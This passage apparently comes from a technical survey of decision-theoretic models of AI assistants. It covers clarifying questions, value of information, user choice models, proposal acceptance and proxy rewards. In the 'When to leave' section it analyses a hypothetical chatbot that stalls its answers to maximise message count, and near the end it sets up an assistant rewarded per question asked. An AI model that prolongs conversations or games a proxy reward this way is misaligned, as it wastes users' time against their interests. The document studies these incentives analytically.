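If the first reply is "A", a second question can't change the assistant's choice, because another "A" confirms it and a "B" only returns the belief in A to 0.6, which still favors A. If the first reply is "B", a second question can change the choice, but it raises the probability of being right only from 0.857 to 0.9, a gain smaller than the 0.1 penalty for asking.

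There is one more possibility to check. If the replies are "B" and then "A", the assistant is back where it started, and asking a third question is worth 0.8 rather than 0.6. Including this option, continuing after the first "B" is worth

$$0.786\times0.982 + 0.214\times0.8 - 0.1 \approx 0.843.$$

This is still slightly below the 0.857 from answering B immediately. After two replies that agree, the assistant is at least 98% sure, so another question can't be worth 0.1. The best policy is therefore to ask once and then answer.

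If the replies were not independent, so that a user who misread the question once would misread it again, the assistant would learn even less from the second reply.

### The value of information

The expected improvement from hearing a reply before choosing an answer is the value of information. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it as

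$$\text{VoI}(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{o\mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big]-\max_y\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h],$$

where $a$ is the question, $o$ is the reply and $y$ is the final answer. Here $U(y)$ leaves out the cost of asking. In the example, the first question is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A second question is worth 0 after "A" and about 0.043 after "B". If the assistant can ask only one more question, it should ask whenever this value is greater than the cost.

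If the assistant's model of the user is correct, the value of information from a clarifying question can't be negative before subtracting any penalty for asking, because the assistant could always ignore the reply. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this for an assistant that updates its belief by Bayes' rule and chooses the best answer from the same set before and after the reply. They also note that the information has no value if the assistant would give the same answer whatever the user replied.

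Many systems instead choose the question that most reduces their uncertainty, usually measured by entropy, which is 0 when the assistant is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely. After a first reply of "A" in the example, the entropy is 0.36 bits. A second question would lower it to 0.21 bits on average, so a system that maximises information gain would assign the question some value. But asking it would lower the user's utility by 0.1, and the user would get the same answer whatever they replied.

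### When the assistant has the wrong model of the user

So far the assistant has known how often users reply correctly. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assistance game, this information is part of the user's policy. A developer can't choose how users will behave, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues fix a model of that policy, $\pi_H(u\mid h,\theta)$, which leaves the assistant with a POMDP. Each message changes the belief by

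$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(u\mid h,\theta).$$

The solution is optimal for users who behave as the model predicts, but for other users it can be worse than a simple guess. Suppose the assistant believes that replies are correct with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.55. It asks, follows the reply and obtains 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45, when answering A at once would have given 0.6. The user loss, meaning the shortfall from the best assistant policy, is 0.15. Even without the 0.1 penalty for asking, following the reply would have given only 0.55.

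The opposite mistake, underestimating how reliable the user's replies are, can be harder to correct. An assistant that believes replies are correct with probability 0.65, when the true probability is 0.9, expects only 0.55 from asking. It therefore answers at once and gets 0.6, which is 0.2 less than it would get on average by asking. Because it never asks, it never sees the replies that would show that its estimate is wrong.

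The list of goals can also be incomplete. If the user wants C but the assistant gives it a probability of zero, no message can raise that probability. The assistant may become nearly certain of A or of B, though both are worth nothing to the user.

Finally, the user and the assistant need to agree on what messages mean. In a mathematical assistance game, saying "A" to request B and "B" to request A works as well as the usual convention if both players do it. If the user follows one convention and the assistant the other, a reply that names the goal correctly nine times in ten leads to the right answer only one time in ten, and $U$ is 0 after subtracting the penalty for asking the question. English speakers already share most of these conventions, but users and assistants still have to learn what particular shorthand requests mean.

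### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies how well a user and an assistant can learn such conventions. In each of $T$ rounds, the user sees a goal $\theta_t$ and chooses an action, which can serve as a message. The assistant responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The goal can change every round, but the sequence of goals is fixed before the first round.

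The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the $\alpha$-approximate assistance regret is

$$R_T^{\alpha}=\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta_t).$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round tends to zero. The paper gives efficient algorithms that achieve this for $\alpha = 1-1/e \approx 0.632$. So if the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the algorithms guarantee about 0.57 per round in the long run, and they may do better in practice.

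It also proves that no efficient algorithm can improve on 0.632 in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Suppose the user has only $k$ messages and each of the assistant's responses satisfies some set of goals. The assistant can attach one response to each message, so finding the best policies means choosing the $k$ responses that together satisfy the most goals. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a $1-1/e$ share of the best possible coverage is computationally hard. This difficulty would disappear if the user had a separate message for every goal and messages affected nothing else. Language has enough messages for this, but people often send short ones that could express many different goals.

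The speed of learning depends on how the user and assistant coordinate. In the first method, the user repeatedly calculates a good pair of policies and follows one of them. The assistant learns the other from the rewards, and has to adjust whenever the user switches to a new pair. Over $T$ rounds with $p$ switches, the assistant's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{Tp}$. The user's algorithm switches about $\sqrt{T}$ times, so total regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. In the second method, the user and assistant agree on a codebook in advance, and the user announces each new policy with a string of actions. Regret then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, cutting the average regret to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds with the first method and 100 times as many with the second.

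These results show what is possible under demanding assumptions. The user has to run an optimisation algorithm, and the assistant has to observe the true reward after each round. Each round contains only one message and one response, so the theorems don't cover a long conversation about a single goal.

The assumption that the goals are fixed in advance is essential. Suppose there are three goals and two messages, and the reward is 1 if the assistant identifies the goal and 0 otherwise. A goal has a better than even chance of success only if the assistant reads some message as that goal more than half the time. This can be true of only one goal per message, so at least one of the three goals has a chance of success of at most 1/2. An adversary who sees the history of play can predict how likely each player is to choose each policy, and can therefore always pick a goal for which the expected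 reward is 1/2 or less.

In hindsight, however, at least one goal came up in no more than a third of the rounds, so a pair of policies that handles the other two would have earned at least 2/3 per round. The regret is therefore at least $(2/3-1/2)T = T/6$, which grows in proportion to $T$. Comparing the players with only 0.632 of what the best fixed pair earns doesn't always help. With five goals and four messages, the best fixed pair earns at least 0.8 per round, and 0.632 × 0.8 is about 0.506, which is still more than the 1/2 per round that the adversary can hold the players to.

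Real users aren't trying to maximise regret, but the positive theorems still don't cover a user whose requests depend on the assistant's earlier answers.

### Deciding when to ask

Even listing the possible goals is difficult for a language model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore built REVOIR, which approximates the calculation in the worked example. In their question-answering experiments, a language model writes five guesses about what the user means, scores how well each fits the conversation, and writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the reply under each guess, updates its belief and estimates how good its answer would then be. REVOIR asks the best question if the expected gain outweighs the burden on the user.

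They tested it on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. They penalized messages that exceeded word budgets, such as 100 words for the user to read and 50 to write. The penalty was zero within the budget and rose to 1 as a message reached twice the budget.

With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answers scored 0.495 out of 1 when the assistant asked no questions, and 0.619 when it was shown the correct answer and only had to reword it. REVOIR scored 0.537 with 1.9 questions on average, and 0.553 with 5.6 questions when the budgets were four times as large. A version that maximised information gain asked 9.1 questions with the larger budgets and scored 0.536. One would expect this if many of its questions reduced uncertainty without improving the answer.

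REVOIR's main advantage was that it asked fewer questions. A standard agent called ReAct, which reasons in text before each step, scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions. The best score, 0.564, came from sampling ReAct 20 times and combining the results, but this used more than three times as many tokens as REVOIR did with its largest budget. Whether REVOIR is better for the user therefore depends on how heavily each question is penalized. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR did better once the penalty per question exceeded 0.008 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

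Users can often correct a wrong answer, which affects when the assistant should ask a clarifying question. Suppose that in the worked example the user always points out a wrong answer and the assistant then gives the right one. Let $c$ be the utility lost to the wrong answer and its correction together. Answering A at once is worth $1-0.4c$, while asking first is worth $1-0.1-0.1c$, so answering at once is better if $c$ is below 1/3. Guessing makes sense for a vague trivia question, where $c$ is small, but not for a request to delete files, where $c$ can be large.

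When the simulated user could correct answers, REVOIR's average number of questions at the smallest budget fell from 1.9 to 1.0, with about 1.25 corrections. ReAct's questions rose from 3.8 to 4.5, even though asking had become less necessary. With larger models that reason before replying, raising the reasoning effort generally led to fewer clarifications but did not consistently improve the answers.

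The assistant can also answer several versions of the question at once, an option missing from models that let it only give one answer or ask a question. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four productions. Its direct answers beat all the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. In the worked example, an answer covering both A and B is worth 1 minus the burden of reading the extra text, so it beats asking once if that burden is below 0.2.

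In a second test, REVOIR planned cooking tasks in a simulated home for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It was given examples of users' preferences and satisfied 59% of preferences for the users in those examples and 56% for new users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR, so asking more questions didn't guarantee a better plan.

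Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR with simulated users who behave differently from its user model. In one test, the simulated user dismissed 20% of clarification requests with replies such as "I don't remember exactly." The main results persisted, and REVOIR's scores also held up at higher dismissal rates. But a dismissal mostly wastes a turn, whereas a confident wrong reply can lead to a wrong answer, as in the example with 55% accuracy, and the test provides less evidence about that kind of error. No live users took part, but nine people read logged conversations, and in 72 of 89 cases they agreed with the simulated user about whether the answer was satisfactory.

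General-purpose models seem to adjust their questioning much less to the task. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models vague requests in shopping, professional work and computer tasks. The hidden state contains the full task and the user's current intent, which becomes more specific during the conversation. After each round, the model ranks 15 possible tasks in a separate thread, which keeps the list out of the conversation. The model decides when to stop talking and start the task.

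With the vaguest requests, the models ranked the right task first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computer tasks, compared with about 7% for random choice. Each model stopped after a similar number of turns in all three areas, about two for GPT-5.4 and between six and nine for Qwen3.5-9B. Under the scoring rule, moving the right task up one place in the ranking was worth as much as five extra turns, so stopping after two was a good choice only if further questions would have revealed very little.

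### Choosing what to ask

Asking more questions doesn't help if the questions are poor. Dai and colleagues had 50 people take the assistant's role in the shopping task, each talking to a simulated user about one of five products and starting from a more specific request than those in the main test. They ranked the right product first 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. The lead over the best model is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but the lead over the median model is much clearer.

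When the models read the people's conversations and made their own guesses, the median success rate rose to 49.5%. This suggests that the models could use the information once they had it, but that their own questions had failed to obtain it. However, the people scored 0.64 on the reward, lower than every model, whose scores ranged from 0.70 to 1.10. The reward counts the right product's place in the ranking and subtracts a little for each turn. The people may have chosen their first product carefully and paid little attention to the order of the other 14. For an assistant that is going to buy one product, the first choice probably matters more than the order of the rest.

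Training can improve the questions. Pranav M R and colleagues started with detailed descriptions of photographs and removed between 1 and 15 details from each. A language model rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and then wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of missing details that it recovered:

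$$u_{\text{rec}}=\frac{\text{missing details in the final description}}{\text{all missing details}}.$$

The gains from successive questions add up to the total information recovered, minus what the assistant could have guessed from the request. Rewarding the final description therefore approximately maximises the total value of information. Asking carried no penalty, but the assistant could ask only as many questions as there were missing details, so it could recover everything only if it wasted no questions.

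On 78 new descriptions, recovery rose from 28% before training to 78% afterwards. When the assistants couldn't ask anything, both versions recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from the questions rather than better guesses. The trained assistant's questions were 22 to 37 words longer on average, so some of the gain may have come from asking for more at once. Most comparisons still favoured the trained assistant after adjusting for the number and length of messages.

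The assistant was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When the trained versions could make that choice and could ask up to twice as many questions as there were missing details, they usually stopped too early, and the share of details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. This is unsurprising, because they had never had that choice in training. Training with simulated users who might stop answering at any point didn't help the assistant with such users. It recovered 66% of the details from them after this training, compared with 69% after training with patient users.

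Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on their shopping task with reinforcement learning, using both the accuracy of the ranking and the number of turns. Its success rate rose from 15% to 24%, and the share of conversations in which it was confident and wrong changed more, falling from 53% to 19%. The average reduction in entropy during a conversation also fell, from 0.29 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the model had become more certain as it talked, but often of the wrong thing, so a fall in an assistant's uncertainty is poor evidence that it has understood the user.

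The most direct evidence about real users comes from a preregistered experiment by Pranav M R and colleagues, with 76 participants and 456 sessions. Each participant tried to reproduce six images, three with the original model and three with the trained one. They wrote their own requests and could stop answering whenever they liked, up to a limit of 15 questions. The trained assistant produced significantly better matches with fewer questions and, although its questions were longer, in less total time. Because participants decided when to stop, the experiment tested the assistant's choice of questions but not its judgement of when to answer. Participants could also see the target image, so they could answer almost any question, whereas someone with only a rough idea of the picture they want may not be able to.

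## The user's choices: what to say, what to accept and when to stop

So far we have modelled the user's replies as random, with probabilities that the assistant learns. But users decide how to phrase a request, whether to accept an answer and when to give up. If we treat the user as the decision-maker, we can model the assistant's behaviour as random instead.

### Prompting as a decision process

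In the MDP that *Foundation Models for Decision Making* gives for prompting, the state is the history $h$, which now ends with the chatbot's latest output, and the action is the next prompt $u$. The chatbot's reply $a$ completes the transition to $h' = (h,u,a)$, so

$$P(h'\mid h,u)=\pi_A(a\mid h,u).$$

A prompt can specify a whole strategy, such as breaking a problem into parts, paraphrasing a question or ranking several answers.

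The paper doesn't specify whose reward the process maximises. For a person seeking help it should be the user's, less the effort. Let $c(u)$ be the cost of writing $u$ and reading the reply, and $L(h)$ the value of stopping now with whatever the conversation has produced. Without discounting, the value of a prompt and of a history are then

$$Q_H(h,u)=-c(u)+\sum_a \pi_A(a\mid h,u)\,V_H(h,u,a),\qquad V_H(h)=\max\Big\{L(h),\ \max_u Q_H(h,u)\Big\}.$$

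To calculate these values, the user has to know $\pi_A$, which describes how the chatbot would respond to each prompt. Suppose someone wants to delete a database table and is typing on a phone, so adding "in a database" lowers their utility by 1.5. The precise request is worth 8.5. The vague request is worth 9 if the chatbot asks which table the user means, but 0 if it explains how to delete a table in a document and the user gives up. The user should therefore leave out the extra words only if the chatbot asks more than 94% of the time. If the user can correct a wrong guess and lose only 3 units of utility in total, the vague request is worth 7 when the chatbot guesses wrong, and the threshold falls to 75%.

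A user who is sure that the chatbot will ask a question, when it actually guesses documents, gets 7 instead of 8.5 but discovers the mistake immediately. A user who wrongly expects a guess spells everything out and gets 8.5 instead of 9. The second mistake can last much longer, because the user never sees the question the chatbot would have asked.

The user may also be unable to see the reward, because someone who asks a chatbot a question often can't tell whether the answer is correct. The user then faces a POMDP too, and has to decide whether checking the answer is worth the effort.

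### Perfect and noisy choices

In the simplest user model, exact maximisation, the user always sends the prompt with the highest $Q_H$. This assumes that the user knows the chatbot's policy, thinks through every later exchange and never makes a mistake. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, point out that any behaviour is optimal for some reward function, so the claim that users are rational is hard to test and tells us little until the modeller restricts what they could want.

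Quantal response allows for mistakes. In its usual form, the Boltzmann model, the probability of a prompt is

$$\pi_H(u\mid h)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q_H(h,u))}{\sum_{u'}\exp(\beta\,Q_H(h,u'))},$$

where $\beta \ge 0$ measures how consistently the user picks better options. At $\beta=0$ the user chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the choices approach exact maximisation.

If the user is back at a keyboard, where the extra words reduce utility by only 0.5, the precise request is worth 9.5, compared with 9 for the vague request followed by a question.

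| $\beta$ | Probability of the precise request | Expected $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 9.31 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 9.48 |

Because the options are close in value, even the noisy user loses only 0.19 on average. If the vague request were worth 0, the same user would choose the precise one more than 99.9% of the time. Under this model, people make fewer mistakes when the options differ more in value, which requires them to sense the size of the difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also describes a version in which 10% of choices are random. With two options, that user picks the better one at most 95% of the time, however large the difference.

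Only the product $\beta Q_H$ appears in the formula, so a researcher can't tell a consistent user with mild preferences from an erratic one with strong preferences by their choices alone. According to the survey, estimating $\beta$ requires a reward the researcher already knows. The standard model for learning from pairwise ratings sets $\beta$ to 1.

The Boltzmann form has two common justifications. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) starts with someone who accepts an average result within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Among the choice distributions with that average, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.19 at $\beta=1$ and 0.02 at $\beta=6$. The other justification, which *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes from Ortega and Braun, is that deliberation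 takes effort. The user starts with default probabilities $q(u)$ and has limited effort for shifting them towards better options. The optimal probabilities are proportional to $q(u)\exp(\beta Q_H(h,u))$, which is the ordinary Boltzmann model if all the defaults are equal.

Default probabilities matter in conversation because the same request can be phrased in many ways. If we add a second vague wording that is also worth 9, the probability of the precise request at $\beta=1$ falls from 0.62 to 0.45, although the user has no new reason to be vague. Dividing the default probability of a vague request between its two wordings restores 0.62. Duplicates cause this trouble because the Boltzmann model keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two options the same whatever else is available. This property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives in the usual sense of the term, although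 *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says that the model violates it.

A more serious objection is that people make systematic mistakes. A short-sighted user might send the vague request every time to save a few words, forgetting the question that will follow. An assistant that assumed Boltzmann choice would conclude that this user doesn't mind questions. In simulations with randomly generated MDPs and a car, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that goals were inferred far less accurately when irrational behaviour was wrongly modelled as Boltzmann choice than when it was modelled correctly.

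*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that fitting $\beta$ to each person helps, but can't always capture a systematic bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead lets $\beta$ vary between judgements, so that training gives less weight to those that are probably biased. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) assigns probabilities to whole policies rather than to separate actions, so the model can treat a user's repeated mistake as a habit and expect it again. In the paper's experiments, this model predicted people's behaviour better than the ordinary one.

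Users also improve with practice, which a fixed $\beta$ doesn't describe. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a user who estimates each option's value, and assumes that the total error in these estimates grows more slowly than the number of choices. The average error then tends to zero, while $\beta$ still represents slips that practice doesn't remove.

### Whether to consult a chatbot

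Before choosing a prompt, the user has to decide whether to use the chatbot. In *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham treats a chatbot as an easy way to reach knowledge that other people have published. In the simplest version of the model, people consult the chatbot exactly when it can answer a question that they can't.

In a fuller version, the user and the chatbot can both extend what they know to new questions. A question $q$ is a list of features, each coded as 1 or −1, and the answer is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its unknown weight $w_i$. Suppose there are four features. The user has learned $w_1+w_2$ and $w_3+w_4$ from the questions (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The chatbot has learned $w_1-w_2$ and $w_3-w_4$ from (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1).

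The answer to the new question, (1, 1, 1, −1), is $(w_1+w_2)+(w_3-w_4)$. The chatbot can compute only the second part. It has no evidence about the first, so it estimates that part as 0 and answers $w_3-w_4$. A user who understands this adds $w_1+w_2$ and gets the exact answer, which neither could have produced alone.

Let $K_Hq$ be the part of the question that the user's experience covers, and $K_Cq$ the part that the chatbot's covers. Cunningham proves that the chatbot's answer is informative exactly when

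$$q^\top (I-K_H)K_C\,q\neq 0,$$

which means that what the user doesn't know overlaps with what the chatbot does know. Swapping $H$ and $C$ shows whether the user has something to add. If only the chatbot has something to add, the user should take its answer directly, and if only the user does, there is no reason to ask. If both do, the user should combine the two answers.

These rules assume that consulting the chatbot costs very little. Cunningham's *A Model of Chatbots* (2025), an earlier draft he has since replaced, makes this cost explicit. In it, a user consults the chatbot if the expected improvement in the answer is greater than the cost.

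The theory predicts that doctors will use chatbots more for legal questions than for medical ones, and that programmers will use them more for Python than for their employer's private software. Cunningham offers these predictions without testing them. He also notes that some uses don't fit the theory, such as alphabetizing a list, which the user could easily do but would rather not.

A larger problem is that the user is supposed to know which questions the chatbot has seen. The earlier draft also considers a user who knows only the size of the chatbot's typical error. If the user's own estimate has error variance $\sigma_H^2$ and the chatbot's has an independent error with variance $\tau^2$, the best weight on the chatbot's answer is

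$$\alpha=\frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2+\tau^2}.$$

With $\sigma_H^2=4$ and $\tau^2=16$, the weight is 0.2, and consulting the chatbot lowers the expected squared error from 4 to 3.2. A user who believes $\tau^2$ is 1 would use a weight of 0.8, which raises the error to 10.4. Apart from the effort of asking, a user who trusts the chatbot too little does no worse than one who ignores it, because any weight between 0 and 0.2 keeps the expected error at or below 4.

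Advice can also change how much people check for themselves, which *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) examines. Suppose two answers are equally likely, a correct one is worth 1, and looking it up reduces $U$ by 0.2. Without a chatbot, the user looks it up, is always right and gets 0.8. If a chatbot gives advice that is right 85% of the time and getting it doesn't reduce $U$, checking would add only 0.15, so the user stops checking. Accuracy falls from 100% to 85%, but $U$ rises from 0.8 to 0.85.

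The paper proves that when there are only two possible states of the world, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions, before subtracting the cost of information. The example is consistent with this theorem, which assumes that the cost depends on how much the information reduces uncertainty. A fixed charge for looking something up is the same however sure the user already is, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

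### When to leave

Once a conversation has started, the user compares the value of another prompt with $L(h)$, the value of stopping. Suppose finding the answer elsewhere would be worth 6 at any point. The chatbot's answer is worth 10, and each round costs 1. If the chatbot gives the answer with probability $p$ in each round and otherwise stalls, staying until the answer arrives is worth

$$10-\frac{1}{p},$$

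because the wait averages $1/p$ rounds. A user who knows $p$ stays only if this is at least 6, so $p$ must be at least 1/4.

A chatbot that earned a point for each message would therefore set $p$ to 1/4 and keep the user for four rounds on average. The user would get 6, compared with 9 from a chatbot that answered immediately, so the user loses 3. Making $p$ any smaller would drive the user away.

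More generally, a user who can leave at any time and correctly predicts the chatbot's behaviour expects, at the start, to get at least the value of the outside option. The assistant can waste at most the amount by which it could have improved on that option. This guarantee holds only on average, so an unlucky user who waits ten rounds for the answer gets 0. The user also cannot recover rounds already spent, and at each point can only compare what staying and leaving would bring from then on.

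Economic models of engagement reach similar conclusions when one side wants only to prolong the interaction. In *Engagement Maximization* (2022), users stop immediately if they have nothing to learn. One optimal way to keep them is to reveal nothing until a random time and then give them the information, much like the stalling chatbot. In *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024), the best schedule for revealing information depends on how burdensome waiting is at different times. When the user is less patient than the other side, revealing a little early keeps the user until waiting becomes relatively less burdensome, and the rest can be revealed later.

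The protection depends on the user's beliefs. If the user thinks that $p$ is 1/2 when it is really 1/10, staying seems worth 8 but is actually worth 0. The protection also depends on the user's alternatives. If finding the answer elsewhere were worth only 2, the chatbot could lower $p$ to 1/8 and the user would still stay.

### Proposals that are hard to judge

The user often decides whether to accept a proposed change, such as a rewritten paragraph or a code edit. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) study users who can judge some proposals better than others. A programmer may accept a small patch but reject a large rewrite that would improve the code, because the rewrite would take too long to check.

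Their model is called ProSE, for proposal-based sequential assistance. The state $s$ is the current draft, and the assistant's action is a proposed draft $\tilde{s}$. In the version they analyse, acceptance makes $\tilde{s}$ the new state and rejection leaves $s$ unchanged. The only reward is the user's value for the final draft. The probability that the user accepts is

$$P(\text{accept})=\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V-\rho\,g(d)]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

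Here $\Delta V$ is the improvement according to the user's preferences, $d$ is the size of the change, and the increasing function $g$ maps size to difficulty. The parameter $\rho$ measures how strongly difficulty deters this user, and $\kappa$ plays the same role as $\beta$. The formula is quantal response with two options and a default that favours rejection more strongly as the change gets larger.

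The assistant doesn't know $\rho$, $\kappa$ or the user's preferences, so it updates its beliefs about all three after each user response. A rejection could mean that the user disliked the proposal or that it was too hard to check. Zhu and colleagues measure how much a response reveals about $\rho$ using the Fisher information, $\kappa^2g(d)^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of acceptance. Their illustration uses $\Delta V=d$, $g(d)=d^2$, $\kappa=1$ and $\rho=0.5$.

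| Size of change, $d$ | Probability of acceptance | Information about $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.5 |

Small changes and very large ones reveal little about a user, because most users can check the small ones and almost everyone rejects the very large ones. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if difficulty eventually outgrows the improvement, the most informative size of change is always one the user will probably reject.

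The same effect appears in the assistant's belief. Suppose $\rho$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. The probability that $\rho$ is 0.5 rises to 0.78 if the user rejects a change of size 3, but only to 0.55 if they reject a change of size 1. An assistant that tries to have every proposal accepted will therefore be slow to learn how large a change the user can handle.

To use this information, the planner PROSE-PLAN looks two proposals ahead and works out how each possible user response would change its belief. In one simulated task, a shared path led to four branches, and the assistant could make up to five proposals to reach the end of the user's preferred branch. When proposals were hard to evaluate, PROSE-PLAN succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs. A planner that also learned about the individual user but looked only one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5%. A planner that looked two proposals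 ahead with full knowledge of the user succeeded in 99%. PROSE-PLAN had no advantage when proposals were easier to evaluate, or when progress along the shared path was already valuable enough.

The second task had two possible goals, a halfway step towards each, and time for only two proposals. PROSE-PLAN always tried a halfway step first and reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of runs. Another planner that looked just as far ahead but ignored how the response would change its belief reached the preferred goal in 55.5%. The difference in value to the user was much smaller, 4.73 compared with 4.54, because the preferred goal was worth 5 and the other was worth 4.

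The simulated users followed the same formula that the planner assumed, so the results test its planning but not whether people respond this way. The reward also leaves out the user's effort. Users are more likely to reject a difficult proposal, but the assistant incurs no penalty for making them read a long one that they will probably reject. Subtracting that effort, as $U$ does, would give the assistant less reason to test users with such proposals.

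### The user as a second agent

An assistant could use any of these user models in its own MDP or POMDP, with the user as part of the environment. Gori and colleagues argue that designers should start from a model with two agents. In their model, the task, the user and the assistant each have a state. In every round, the user observes the situation, updates their own state and acts on the task, and then the assistant does the same. Each may not see everything, and their rewards can differ, so the model is a partially observable stochastic game. Gori and colleagues define assistance as behaviour intended to maximise the user's reward.

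Their main argument, like that of Barlier and colleagues, is that users change their behaviour in response to the assistant. In the table-deletion example, an MDP fitted to present users assigns a value of 7 to guessing "document" and 8 to asking, so its optimal policy is to ask. Suppose instead that the assistant always explained documents after a vague request, and everyone knew it. The three in ten users who mean a database would add the extra words and get 9.5, while the rest would make a vague request and get 10, for an average of 9.85. If everyone knew that the assistant always asks, they would all spell out the request and get 9.5. Guessing is therefore better once users have adapted, so the policy from the MDP is the wrong one.

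Gori and colleagues add that users may compensate for a poor assistant and make its choices look good. If the assistant always explained databases, people who meant documents would learn to say so, and the average would be 9.65. All its answers would be correct with either default, so a record of correct answers wouldn't show that "document" is the better default.

They also use the model to give precise meanings to several familiar terms:

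- **Adaptation** means that the assistant's policy changes over time as a result of past interactions.
- **Augmentation** means that the assistant can bring the task into a state that no action by the user could reach.
- **Delegation** means that the user and the assistant can both make the same change to the task. Its extent is the share of such changes that the assistant makes, so an assistant that makes 30 of 40 has a share of 0.75.

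Gori and colleagues call a chatbot with fixed weights reactive, not adaptive, even if it uses everything said earlier in the conversation, because the same policy is responding to a longer history. A chatbot that stores notes about a user would also be reactive, while one that adjusted its weights would be adaptive, even if the user couldn't tell the difference. Whether a chatbot provides augmentation depends heavily on how the modeller describes the user's actions. A person could type any text, so a chatbot that drafts a contract counts as delegation unless the model limits users to what they know how to write. Gori and colleagues don't claim that their definitions are the only correct ones.

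The full game is usually impossible to solve exactly, even when both agents have the same reward. Gori and colleagues therefore expect that assistants will mostly run single-agent models that designers derive from the two-agent one. Such a model can represent the user's goals, knowledge and habits as hidden states instead of treating the user's behaviour as noise. A designer could build the same POMDP without mentioning a second agent, so much of the benefit comes from having a good user model. The two-agent view adds most when users would respond to a change in the assistant's policy, as in the table-deletion example. Gori and colleagues' worked examples, a cursor aid and a vocabulary tutor, use synthetic users, so they don't show whether assistants designed this way serve people better.

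## The assistant's reward and how it departs from user utility

In the last two sections, most of the assistants tried to maximise $U$ and fell short because they knew too little about the user. But nobody can observe $U$ directly, so a developer has to train on a proxy reward, something measurable such as a rating or the length of a session. If $\pi_R$ is the assistant policy that does best on this reward, the user loss is

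$$L(\pi_R)=\max_{\pi_A}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_R}[U].$$

The maximum is over policies with the same information about the user, so the loss measures only the utility that better choices would have gained. A proxy can differ greatly from $U$ and still cause no loss if the same policy is best under both.

### Where the reward comes from

A common reward signal is a person's rating of a single reply, or their choice between two replies. The rater judges only the reply itself, so the rating leaves out the reply's effect on later rounds.

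Developers can also check whether the assistant completed the task, for example by running its code against tests or comparing its answer with a reference. These checks measure most of the value of the outcome, but they leave out the user's time and anything the tests don't cover.

A satisfaction score for the whole conversation can reflect the later rounds and the effort involved, but only as far as the user notices them. For example, a patient may give a high score because they didn't notice that a confident answer was wrong.

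Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, distinguish plentiful short-term feedback, such as clicks and replies, from slower and scarcer long-term signals, such as whether people return each week or renew a subscription. The policy that does best on short-term feedback can do much worse on the long-term signals. They therefore use the short-term data to learn a small family of promising policies, and the long-term data only to choose among them. In an example they constructed with 50 parameters, 49 of which can be determined from short-term data, this reduces the long-term data needed by about 98%.

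Renewals are probably closer to $U$ than clicks are, but they don't show why people stay. Many of these measures also reward the assistant for time spent in conversation, which $U$ counts as a penalty.

### A reward for each question

In the earlier clarification example, the user wants A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, each question lowers $U$ by 0.1, and each reply names the user's goal correctly nine times in ten. The best policy asks once and gives the user 0.8. Now suppose the assistant also gains 0.15 for each question the user answers, and can ask at most three. After $n$ questions, its reward is

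$$R=U+0.15n.$$

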